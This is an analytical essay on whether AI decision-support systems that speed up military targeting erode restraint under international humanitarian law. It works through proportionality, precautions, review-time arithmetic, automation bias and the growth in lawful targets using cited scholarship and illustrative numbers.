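# Whether Faster AI Decision Cycles Erode Restraint in Armed Conflict

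## Restraint in war and what faster decisions change

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, rank them and match weapons to them, work that once took large staffs days. Supporters expect this to keep commanders better informed and perhaps reduce civilian deaths. Critics fear that people who approve attacks at machine speed will stop considering them carefully. Restraint in this debate can mean obeying the laws of war, using less force than those laws allow, or keeping a conflict from growing. Faster decisions may not affect all three in the same way.

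### The legal limits on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but similar rules exist in customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its online casebook that these customary rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

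Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Article 48). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The timing matters for the speed of decisions because a warehouse that held shells on Monday may hold flour by Thursday. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.

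Proportionality (Article 51) prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on the harm and advantage the attacker expected, so the death toll alone does not show whether an attack was proportionate.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, turns those two rules into tasks. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. These steps take time, but the protocol sets no minimum time for them. What is "feasible" depends on the situation, including how long the attacker has.

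Suppose an army finds an ammunition store next to a bakery. It watches for three days, learns that the bakery empties at six in the evening, and strikes at two in the morning with a small bomb, expecting to crack a wall. That attack passes. A strike at noon with a large bomb, expected to kill thirty customers and destroy a few crates of rifle rounds, would fail for two reasons. The expected deaths are excessive, and the planners ignored an obvious way to avoid them, since they could have hit the crates just as well that night.

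On 12 April 1999 NATO aircraft hit a passenger train on a railway bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia, reportedly killing at least 12 civilians. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia*, NATO said the bridge was the target. General Wesley Clark, the alliance's commander in Europe, said the pilot had launched the weapon from several miles away and saw the train with less than a second to go. If so, nobody could have cancelled that bomb, but the aircraft then dropped a second one. In a passage that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, Amnesty argued that continuing after hitting the train suggested a mission to destroy the bridge no matter how many civilians died, which would violate distinction and proportionality. How much time an attacker had can also be disputed. The same passage cites a German newspaper's report that NATO had shown the press the cockpit video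 at three times its real speed.

### How forces choose and strike targets

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the results of a strike. American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides it into six phases, which often overlap. First, a commander sets objectives and guidance. Analysts then study the enemy's systems, develop individual targets and place them on lists. Staff work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect, and the commander decides and assigns forces. Finally, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess what it achieved.

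A strike on a known fuel depot can go through all of this without hurry. The doctrinal term is deliberate targeting. Staff check the depot against intelligence and the law, put it on a list, and either schedule the attack or hold it ready on call. This work can begin before the war starts.

A rocket launcher that rolls out of a barn calls for dynamic targeting, which usually takes place within the current 24-hour period of operations. The crew or headquarters must find it, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage, and assess the result. NATO (2016) uses much the same sequence, with an added step for exploiting the result. Italy's reservation to that doctrine places positive identification of a dynamic target in the "fix" step. Positive identification, the check that matters most for distinction, may therefore fall in the middle of a hurried sequence.

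Formally, the Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike, provided that they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Dynamic targeting also seems to be more common in practice, at least in training. Mark Odom, a retired American brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that divisions in repeated large exercises discard their deliberate plan on the day and strike dynamically. He adds that they do not record damage separately for the two processes, so they cannot tell which one produced a given result. This leaves a gap in the data needed to compare slow strikes with fast ones.

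### What decision-support systems shorten

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), such software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or prescribe an action, for instance by nominating a target. Older systems followed hand-written rules, while newer ones rely on machine learning. Policymakers have taken notice of the newer systems because of their reported use by Israel in Gaza and by belligerents in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

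Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it may kill the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes a death only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction can be unclear. For example, the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself.

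Blanchard and Bruun examine each phase of the cycle. They consider AI help in setting a campaign's goals more aspiration than fact, but forces reportedly already use AI to nominate and rank targets, for example by flagging people whose movements and habits resemble those of known suspects. AI can also track a chosen target, suggest an available weapon and assess damage afterwards. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, that helps a user choose the munition.

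These tools affect the decision to different degrees, so *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with separate problems. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, makes a similar distinction using the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American strategist John Boyd devised to explain air combat in the Korean War. Some systems, such as the US Army's TITAN ground stations, gather and display battlefield data and so speed up observing and orienting. Others, such as the planning prototype Thunderforge, propose courses of action. A commander who uses Thunderforge starts faster, but with options that someone else's software generated.

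Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2024, point out that AI does well when people can state a goal mathematically, as with choosing a type of weapon or positioning forces. Legal judgements, such as whether thirty expected deaths are excessive for a given advantage, cannot be stated that way. Zhou and Greipl conclude that software may inform such judgements but must not replace them. They also see benefits in using AI, such as faster collection of information about where civilians are and recommendations of weapons that would harm fewer of them.

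Computers cannot speed up every step before a strike. A careful force watches the "pattern of life" around the target, meaning who comes and goes and when, and it can learn this only as fast as people go about their routines. In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed 10 civilians; the responsible commander said that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, cite the case in support of "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to see and understand more and to find alternatives to the strike.

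Time that AI saves on search could be spent watching, but Stewart and Hinds doubt that this would make forces more patient. They argue that commanders come to understand a situation by working through the planning, so a commander who receives a finished plan has more time but lacks that understanding. This is a plausible argument about how staffs learn, but the Kabul case does not test it. Kabul is evidence of the harm haste can do, and offers little evidence of how a force would use time saved by software.

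### Time per target, throughput and the source of the pressure

"Faster" can mean several things here. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes decisions and acts on them. Throughput is the number of targets that it processes in a given period. Neither is the same as the attention that a person gives to one target, though simple arithmetic connects them:

attention per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets reviewed

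Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day can spend 30 minutes on each of 160 target nominations. If software raises the number to 1,600 a day and the same ten review them all, each nomination gets three minutes. The headquarters could keep the 30-minute review by adding 90 reviewers, or by reviewing only one nomination in ten and not striking the rest.

Elapsed time includes waiting as well as deliberation. A file that needs 30 minutes of reading may spend two days waiting between offices, and software that removes the wait makes the force much faster without shortening the reading. A report that a force has cut its targeting cycle from days to hours therefore does not show whether anyone is thinking less.

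The source of the time pressure also matters. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time. Its example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and no headquarters can extend that time. Its example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where Israeli superiors reportedly pressed reviewers to keep up with the software's output. A force can relieve induced pressure by deciding to go slower. AI might ease inherent pressure by detecting a launch sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues warn that people must then check whether the detection is true, which may use up the time gained.

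Many cases fall between the two. American doctrine uses the term "time-sensitive targets" both for things that endanger friendly forces or civilians and for things that are merely valuable and fleeting. A missile about to launch imposes a deadline. An enemy commander seen in a car will also be gone in minutes, but the force may lose only an opportunity if it lets the car go. How much of that pressure counts as induced depends on how badly the force wanted the target, which is partly its own choice.

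### Three questions for the evidence

The general worry about speed becomes testable once it is split up.

| Question | Would suggest that speed erodes restraint | Would suggest that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do violations rise? | Unlawful attacks per hundred strikes increase as review time falls, for similar targets in similar surroundings | The rate holds steady or falls, for instance because faster data reveal civilians in time to cancel |
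| Does lawful but avoidable force rise? | With aims and threat unchanged, commanders strike a larger share of the lawful targets on a longer list, or accept more civilian harm for targets of equal value | Commanders leave the surplus alone, or spend saved time on watching longer and using smaller weapons |
| Does escalation become likelier? | In the same crisis, people with less time or faster tools choose more violent or wider action | They choose the same or milder action, or use earlier warning to wait |

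The rate of violations can fall while the total rises. If a force speeds up from 100 strikes, 2 of them unlawful, to 1,000 strikes, 10 of them unlawful, its violation rate halves but its total violations increase fivefold. Both figures are useful, but neither can be derived from a count of civilian deaths, because IHL permits some incidental harm and a careful attacker can still hit civilians by mistake.

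Avoidable force is harder to measure, and the category is narrower than it looks because the law already rules out some unnecessary harm. Article 57 obliges attackers to minimise incidental harm as far as feasible and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, to pick the one least dangerous to civilians. Avoidable force therefore covers only force that a commander may lawfully use but could do without, such as a strike on a minor depot when the campaign is already succeeding. Strategic restraint means choosing to forgo such force. A shortage of analysts or weapons can also limit force, but this isn't restraint because the commander hasn't chosen it.

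Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. It can follow from a lawful strike or from a mistake. Amoroso and colleagues discuss one such mistake, "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it believes in good faith, but wrongly, that it is under attack. McCauley (2026) argues in *Promise or peril?* that AI decision support could shift the thresholds of warfare and lead to serious escalation.

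For all three questions, the comparison has to hold other factors constant. If a government buys targeting software and loosens its rules of engagement in the same month, a later rise in civilian deaths could be due to either change or both.

The second question also needs different evidence from the first because it concerns a norm, not a legal rule. A legal rule binds even commanders who dislike it, and breaking it can lead to a trial. A norm here is a shared expectation about how much force is appropriate, and it lasts only as long as people keep acting on it and object when others do not. Armed forces write some of their norms down as policy. NATO, for example, keeps a no-strike list. According to one national reservation to its 2016 doctrine, an entity may be on the list for policy reasons, so attacking it would not always break the law. A commander could quickly remove such an entry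 without giving a court anything to examine.

Legal arguments can even hide a loss of restraint. *Deciding with AI Systems*, a post on military decision-making from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a trend towards using international humanitarian law to justify destruction, when its purpose was protection. A force that answers every criticism by showing that each strike was lawful may be telling the truth, yet may still have abandoned a habit of holding back. To find out, an investigator would need records of which lawful targets commanders chose not to strike and why, but armed forces seldom publish them.

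## How time pressure affects the legal judgement of a single attack

A hurried attacker can break the law by striking something that is not a lawful target, or by striking a lawful target when the expected civilian harm is excessive. Investigators can often establish afterwards that a supposed barracks was a school, but they will find it much harder to show that a commander gave too little weight to the people living next to a real barracks.

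### Weighing harm against advantage

Suppose planners expect a strike on an enemy radio relay to kill four people in the flats below. The four lives and the disrupted radio traffic have no common unit, so the commander must use judgement, not just calculation. The usual legal test is whether a reasonable commander, making reasonable use of the information available at the time, would have expected the harm to be excessive. Reasonable commanders can disagree about the relay, and one commander could properly reach different answers in the same week. The relay may matter a great deal just before an enemy offensive but hardly at all once the enemy has moved its traffic to another network.

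In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to a computation. Forces already use casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and tables that score the risk to civilians. Some have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. Dorsey sees AI as continuing this long trend towards quantification and worsening its risks through greater speed and scale.

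Suppose the reviewer's screen shows "4", the estimated number of civilian deaths from an attack on the relay. A reviewer with an hour might ask when anyone last counted the residents, whether the figure averages day and night, and whether families fleeing the front have since moved in. The reviewer might also ask whether the estimate covers fire and falling masonry or only the blast. Even an accurate count of deaths would be incomplete, because the proportionality rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian objects, such as the pump that supplies the street with water. The figure also leaves out the relay's military value that day. Someone in the headquarters could probably answer most of these questions, but not in the two minutes before the next file arrives, so the reviewer relies on the estimate.

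Amoroso and colleagues describe two habits of mind that could make such a number hard to disregard. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and to judge from the information in front of them while neglecting what is missing. Officers also have a career motive to defer to the software, because one who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues are applying general psychology, so experiments on automation bias among soldiers are a better test of the claim.

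Estimating civilian deaths is also useful because it makes staff consider civilians at all, and a cut-off value slows the strikes with the highest estimates by sending them up the chain of command. Dorsey acknowledges that quantification did not begin with AI. Staff with more time could treat a casualty estimate just as mechanically. The harm specific to speed is that staff lose the chance to question the estimate.

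Commanders can also misuse a number without any software. Opinio Juris' *The Need for Speed* (2024) lists, among reported Israeli practices, an advance authorisation of up to 20 civilian casualties for each low-level Hamas target. Such an allowance saves time because it settles how many civilian casualties are acceptable before anyone has examined the specific target. But a force could adopt this policy whatever the pace of its operations.

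### Where verification takes time

Staff must also verify that the target is lawful. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides this work into stages, using as an example the software that Israel reportedly used to find members of armed groups in Gaza. Wolf does not vouch for those reports. The paper also does not sort the stages by when they take up time, but that timing matters for the argument about speed.

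| Stage | What staff settle | When it takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects are lawful targets, for instance members of an armed group | Once for a whole class, often before any nomination |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort targets from non-targets | Once, including testing |
| Choice of features | Which signs count, such as a uniform or a pattern of phone use, and how many a person must show | Once, and again whenever behaviour changes |
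| Classification | Whether this particular person or object belongs to the class | For every nomination |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this address is the one on the list | For every strike, close to the moment of attack |

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, because a careless decision at one stage can undo careful work at another. In Wolf's example, planners properly establish that a factory is a military objective, but then order pilots to bomb from so high that the pilots cannot tell it from similar civilian factories.

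Much of this checking can happen before a target is nominated. An army that has spent months testing the features it uses to classify targets may need less time to review each nomination, so a short final review does not by itself prove carelessness. But the earlier work becomes outdated. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that fast systems can turn old database errors into strikes before anyone catches them, and they interpret the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, this way.

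The choice of signs used to identify fighters also determines how much work reaches the final reviewer. Wolf imagines software that checks people against a list of signs. Someone who shows every sign has a 99 per cent chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters show every sign, so an army that required them all would miss the other half. If it accepted people who showed nine-tenths of the signs, it would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Reviewers would then have more files to check, and a larger share of those files would be on civilians.

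Wolf thinks reviewers are unlikely to retrace how the software came to nominate a target, because it combines many signs and military operations usually allow little time. They can still look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the nomination looks right. Wolf calls this a plausibility test and expects its success to depend on the time available, the reviewers' training and hours, and how understandable the software is. Reviewers can also check a fact that the software has not used, but any such extra check means either fewer targets or more reviewers.

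*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. An invented example shows how speed and system error combine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong. Unhurried reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes and hurried reviewers catch 30, so haste adds 50 wrongful approvals. If better software makes only 10 mistakes and reviewers catch the same proportions, haste adds 5.

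To replace these invented numbers with real ones, an army would have to measure the software's error rate where the army is fighting and what share of those errors reviewers catch when working at different speeds. Wolf lists establishing the error rate as the first precaution when software sorts people by indirect signs. Without that rate, an army cannot know how much time its reviewers need.

### The arithmetic of review time

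In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours have 14,400 minutes between them. If they must review 1,000 targets, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each.

| Reviewers | Targets in 12 hours | Minutes per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 500 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 1.2 |
| 240 | 12,000 | 14.4 |

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the US Defense Department hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or 12,000 in 12 hours. At that rate, 20 people dividing the work could spend 72 seconds on each target.

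The figure of 14.4 minutes is generous because it leaves no time for meals, handovers or computer delays. If these take up a quarter of the shift, 10.8 minutes remain per target. If staff instead work the full shift but two people examine each target independently, each person has 7.2 minutes.

However, a sensible headquarters would spend more than the average time on difficult targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are simple, such as tanks in open country, and take five minutes each. Reviewers would then have 9,900 minutes for the other 100, or 99 minutes each. This triage could preserve much of the careful review if someone sorts the targets correctly. But if software does the sorting and labels a block of flats as simple, reviewers will give it only five minutes.

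IHL sets no minimum review time, so none of these figures shows that an army has broken the law. Extra reviewers also cannot replace observation. A force that needs a separate drone for each site and can keep 50 in the air would take 20 days to watch 1,000 sites for one day each, however many reviewers it has.

### Whether an army can plead its own pace

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so it matters whether an army that chose its own pace can cite a lack of time as a reason for taking fewer precautions. A 1996 treaty protocol on mines and booby-traps defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers usually interpret "feasible" in Article 57 in much the same way.

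Wolf concludes that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians the precaution spares. The disadvantage may be delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. Wolf adds that this weighing does not have to use the same standard as the proportionality assessment.

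On this view, unreliable software calls for more checking than reliable software. Wolf compares a system in which 20 of every 100 people flagged are civilians with one in which 1 of every 100 is. For every 1,000 people flagged, a check that halved the error rate would remove 100 civilians with the first system but only 5 with the second, so an army could more easily justify omitting the check with the second system.

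For Wolf, the drawbacks of longer review include the targets that reviewers then do not get to. That seems to let a headquarters with 20 reviewers and 1,000 nominations argue that 15 minutes on each was all that was practicable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing written for United Nations talks in Geneva that June, rejects this defence. It argues that a party to a conflict "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. On this view, a party whose own choice of an AI-enabled method leaves too little time for verification remains responsible for the precautions it missed.

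Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, cites no court judgment for this rule, and its footnote refers only to Dorsey and Bo. The treaty nevertheless supports the position, because Article 57 also governs the choice of means and methods of attack. The duty of precaution therefore applies to the decision to adopt a fast method, and an army must answer for that decision even if every reviewer later did all that the remaining minutes allowed. Wolf's analysis partly supports this conclusion. If a slower method that relies on people would produce fewer false targets than a faster one that uses software, the army must consider whether the slower method is feasible. Wolf adds that software is not necessarily less accurate.

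There is still disagreement over which disadvantages of slowing down should count in the legal judgement. In 2025 British forces tried out a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters presented it as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so help to double the army's lethality. An army with such a system may have a good reason to hurry if its targets are rocket launchers that move soon after firing, because a slower attack would let them escape and fire again. It is hard to see why the law should ignore that. An ammunition depot will usually still be there the next day. The fairest reading is probably that an army may count what it would lose by taking longer over a particular target, but not the length of a queue of targets that its own software created.

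Even a good reason for haste has limited legal effect. As Wolf points out, an attack without a given precaution must still satisfy distinction and proportionality. A reviewer who runs out of time while still in doubt about a person's status must therefore not approve an attack on that person. This safeguard works only if the reviewer has doubts, and someone who has spent 72 seconds on a file may not have seen any reason for them.

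Woodcock and Dorsey fear a slower change in the standard itself. The legal test for a commander's decision is whether it was reasonable, and officers learn what is reasonable partly from how other officers work. If high tempo becomes normal, they argue, armies may come to accept thinner precautions as "feasible" and more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. They present this as a risk and insist that the legal duties still apply. To confirm that the standard is changing this way, researchers would need to find military manuals, investigations or court rulings that accept shorter checks because they have become common.

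They also defend friction, the delays and obstacles in a targeting process, as a space for "verification, doubt, and legal assessment". Some friction does provide that space. A lawyer's question, for example, may delay a strike by an hour and save a family. But while a file is waiting between offices, nobody is checking it, and its information goes out of date.

### Whether faster analysis buys time for care

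Supporters of decision-support systems can therefore argue that speed in the right places helps civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises their argument that faster data processing and better prediction could reduce human error and limit civilian harm. Perry World House doubts this, citing reports from Gaza that the software can make unlawful harm worse. Dorsey focuses on the dangers but accepts that the tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

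Suppose an analyst needs two hours to prepare a target file, spending 100 minutes finding images, maps and reports and 20 minutes judging them. If software cuts the search to 10 minutes, the analyst can spend an hour on judgement and still finish 50 minutes early. The army could use those 50 minutes to warn residents or to wait until a street has emptied. The software might also find a recent report of displaced families that a tired analyst would have missed.

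Speed can also protect people after the last check on a target. The longer the interval between that check and the explosion, the more likely somebody is to walk into the building. Quick communications shorten the interval and help a cancellation reach the pilot in time. When the enemy imposes the deadline, for example by preparing to launch a rocket, a commander without fast analysis may have to decide with less information. A commander who has a reliable tool for spotting civilians and does not use it may even be failing to take a feasible precaution.

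Stewart and Hinds (2023) note in *Algorithms of war* that the ICRC accepts part of this case. They have their own doubts about saved time because they think slowness is useful throughout the process, not only at the final decision.

One argument for slowing down is that it lets a force see more, understand more and develop more options. Archived video is a poor substitute for watching longer. Before the Kabul drone strike, for example, it could not have shown how the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed people's movements in the city. Automated aids can also weaken understanding by making their users less alert.

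Stewart and Hinds point out that extra time lets other units move into position, which may give the commander a less destructive plan or a way to avoid using force at all. It also lets civilians take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave. Faster review does not provide these benefits. Even if a headquarters could verify a target perfectly in one second, an immediate attack would give people nearby no time to leave.

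Stewart and Hinds show that time saved on searching does not automatically go to observation or warning, because somebody has to decide to use it that way and a drone has to be available. They offer no figures comparing civilian harm at different tempos.

Amoroso and colleagues object that in nuclear warning, checking a system's output can use up the time it saves. The same objection applies to ordinary targeting. If software saves 90 minutes of searching and a proper check of its results takes 30, the army gains an hour. If the system is so opaque that checking takes two hours, the army either loses half an hour by using it or skips the check.

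How commanders run the headquarters largely determines how any remaining time is used. In the reports from Gaza that Amoroso and colleagues discuss, a source said that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they generated. Under that incentive, a reviewer who spends a saved hour watching a house looks unproductive. A commander could instead measure how many errors reviewers catch and protect those who reject a nomination in good faith. The supply of bombs also matters, because a force with few has an obvious reason to use spare time choosing among targets, while a force with plenty may use it to strike more of them.

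Whether an army first sets its checks or its number of strikes may matter most. If it first decides what checks each type of target needs, and then strikes only as many targets as its staff can check, finding targets faster doesn't weaken the checks. If it first sets a daily number of strikes, staff have to fit the checks into whatever time is left. Comparing timestamps on approved and rejected files from before and after the software was introduced would show whether reviewers had gained or lost time for each target.

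## Why a larger supply of lawful targets could weaken restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, legal scholars at Israeli universities, argue that an army could become far more destructive than it was even if it solved the problem of hurried review by hiring enough analysts and testing its software, and struck only lawful targets. Their argument appears in "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). Shereshevsky restates it more briefly in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

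The argument starts from the fact that international humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have usually attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, partly by choice and partly because they could not find more. AI makes targets much easier to find. An army that uses it can therefore attack many more of the targets the law allows without breaking any rule, and the law would then protect people less well than it did when armies attacked far fewer.

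### A permission that nobody has to use

A commander who lets a retreating column escape may have to explain the decision to a superior, but has not violated IHL. In *Programmed to Obey*, an earlier article about autonomous weapons, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) add that the laws of war do not even encourage armies to attack every lawful target. They think this freedom not to attack makes armies less likely to slide into total war simply by applying the rules.

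Attempts to turn such restraint into a duty have had little success. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC argued that the principles of humanity and military necessity require attackers to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. This would sometimes oblige soldiers to capture an enemy instead of killing him. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance. On the prevailing view, a soldier who shoots an enemy he could easily have captured has usually done nothing unlawful.

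### Why armies have held back

Some of the reasons are moral. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw him as "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky use it to show that a soldier can choose not to use a power that the law grants.

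Armies also hold back for practical reasons, such as the cost of bombs and the risk that a strike will reveal how they get their intelligence. *Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) describes how kings in seventeenth-century Europe preferred to settle wars in pitched battles because their professional armies were expensive to maintain and even more expensive to replace. From the end of the eighteenth century, and especially in the Napoleonic wars, states put all their resources into fighting, and legal limits on the overall amount of force became almost obsolete. Mass mobilisation caused that change, so the case is weak evidence about software, but it shows that a legal principle can lose its effect when a practical limit it depends on disappears.

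Finally, armies have lacked the means to find everything they could lawfully attack. Shany and Shereshevsky count this shortage as a source of strategic restraint, so they use the term for more than deliberate choice. The broader use is helpful because an army that can find only 100 targets a year never has to decide whether it would be right to strike 18,000, and its officers may have no policy on the matter. Once software identifies 18,000 targets, only a deliberate decision will keep the number of strikes down.

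*Programmed to Obey* objects to autonomous weapons because they could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, with nobody able to relent at the last moment. Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend this objection to decision-support systems that only recommend targets, because the person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it for any reason, including pity. Their later argument is compatible with this position because it does not depend on anyone losing the power to refuse.

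Suppose officers decline 40 of every 100 lawful targets. With 100 targets a year, they approve 60 strikes. If they declined the same share of 18,250 targets, they would approve 10,950. To keep the number at 60, they would have to decline more than 99 per cent of the targets, which would require a different idea of what makes a target worth attacking. Because they would be looking at a file, they might also feel less pity than Orwell did when he looked at a man.

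### From 100 targets a year to 50 a day

In Shereshevsky's illustration, people working by traditional methods might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Shereshevsky describes the effect as "pushing practice closer to the outer legal limits of warfare".

Software may also make fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that 10 per cent of the targets people find are wrong, but only 5 per cent of those software finds. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that the rate for software stays the same however many of its targets the army strikes.

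| Source of targets | Strikes in a year | Error rate | Wrong targets | Correct targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Software | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Software | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Software | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| Software | 18,250 | 5% | about 912 | about 17,338 |

The better software halves the error rate, so if the army strikes as many targets as before, it hits 5 wrong targets a year instead of 10. If it strikes twice as many, the number returns to 10. If it strikes everything on the list, the number rises to about 912. To keep the number at 10 while striking the whole list, the army would need software that is wrong only once in 1,825 targets.

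Shereshevsky leaves errors at scale out of the essay and is more concerned with the last column. Suppose strikes on correct targets kill an average of two nearby civilians each, and every strike is proportionate. Incidental deaths then rise from 180 a year to about 34,700. Better target identification would not reduce this number, because none of these deaths results from a mistake. Smaller weapons or better timing might, but to bring the total back to 180, the average would have to fall from two deaths per strike to about one per hundred strikes.

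### Harm that no single approval counts

The proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time. In the example above, each reviewer would weigh two deaths against the military advantage of one strike and approve it. Each approval may be correct, but no reviewer's file would include the total of 34,700 deaths. Lubell and Cohen argued in 2020 that, in modern wars generally, each attack may be proportionate while the civilian casualties add up to an intolerable number.

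Staff applying the rule can take some accumulated harm into account, if they know about it. If a town has ten pharmacies, each next door to a lawful target, and one burns down, its customers can walk to another. Once nine have burned down, losing the tenth would leave the town without medicine, and a reviewer who knows this should treat that loss as much more serious. The military advantage also changes, since killing one more soldier from a battalion that has already collapsed may achieve very little.

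Speed can remove this protection. If ten reviewers approve the ten strikes on the same morning, each may be using a map on which the other nine pharmacies are still open. A slower army would see the effects of the first strikes before it decided on the last. A fast army could get the same benefit by keeping a shared, up-to-date record of damage and requiring reviewers to consult it. The record would help reviewers account for the greater harm of destroying a town's last pharmacy, but it would not make strikes harder to justify as deaths add up, because the law gives the thousandth family killed no more weight than the first.

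A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs when states may resort to force and has its own proportionality requirement. Lubell and Cohen explain why this requirement often fails as a test of a war's total harm. Many lawyers apply it mainly to the initial decision to fight, so it may not help if casualties mount later. It is also unclear whether it applies to wars between a state and an armed group, which are now more common than wars between states. Beer (2017), in *Military Strategy*, similarly calls strategy the "blind spot" of IHL.

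Lubell and Cohen want to fill the gap with "strategic proportionality", under which a party to a conflict would keep weighing the overall harm against its strategic objectives throughout the fighting. They present this as law that ought to exist, though they find some basis for it in general principles and in what states already do. The gap is older than military AI, but faster targeting would let an army cause the same total harm in weeks instead of years, leaving governments less time to notice and react.

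### How a new practice becomes normal

The argument so far is that an army could use more force under unchanged standards, but those standards may also change. States usually establish norms in public, for example by negotiating texts at the United Nations. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, reports on a research project led by Ingvild Bode that studies how everyday practices also create norms. Bode developed this idea with Hendrik Huelss. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that debates about the law and ethics of autonomous weapons overlook how the weapons may shape norms.

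In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss use air defence as their main example of a change in standards that has already happened. They write that armies have used air-defence systems with autonomous features for decades, and that this use has gradually set standards for what counts as meaningful human control. Extending their argument from autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets seems fair, because both come with routines, and people who follow a routine every day tend to regard it as proper.

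In a hypothetical army, a colonel must at first approve every strike on an ordinary fighter at home. About ten cases arrive each week, and the colonel rejects most of them as not worth the risk to the fighter's family. Then the army buys software that nominates 300 a week, more than the colonel can read. To clear the backlog, headquarters loosens the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force. Captains may now approve any of these strikes if they expect fewer than three civilian deaths, although nobody has decided that ordinary fighters matter more than before.

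Two years later some of the captains are colonels, and the army's lawyers have thousands of approved files to compare with each new one. An officer who wants to spare ordinary fighters must explain why their case differs from those already approved. When another army adopts similar software, its government can answer critics by pointing to the first army's practice.

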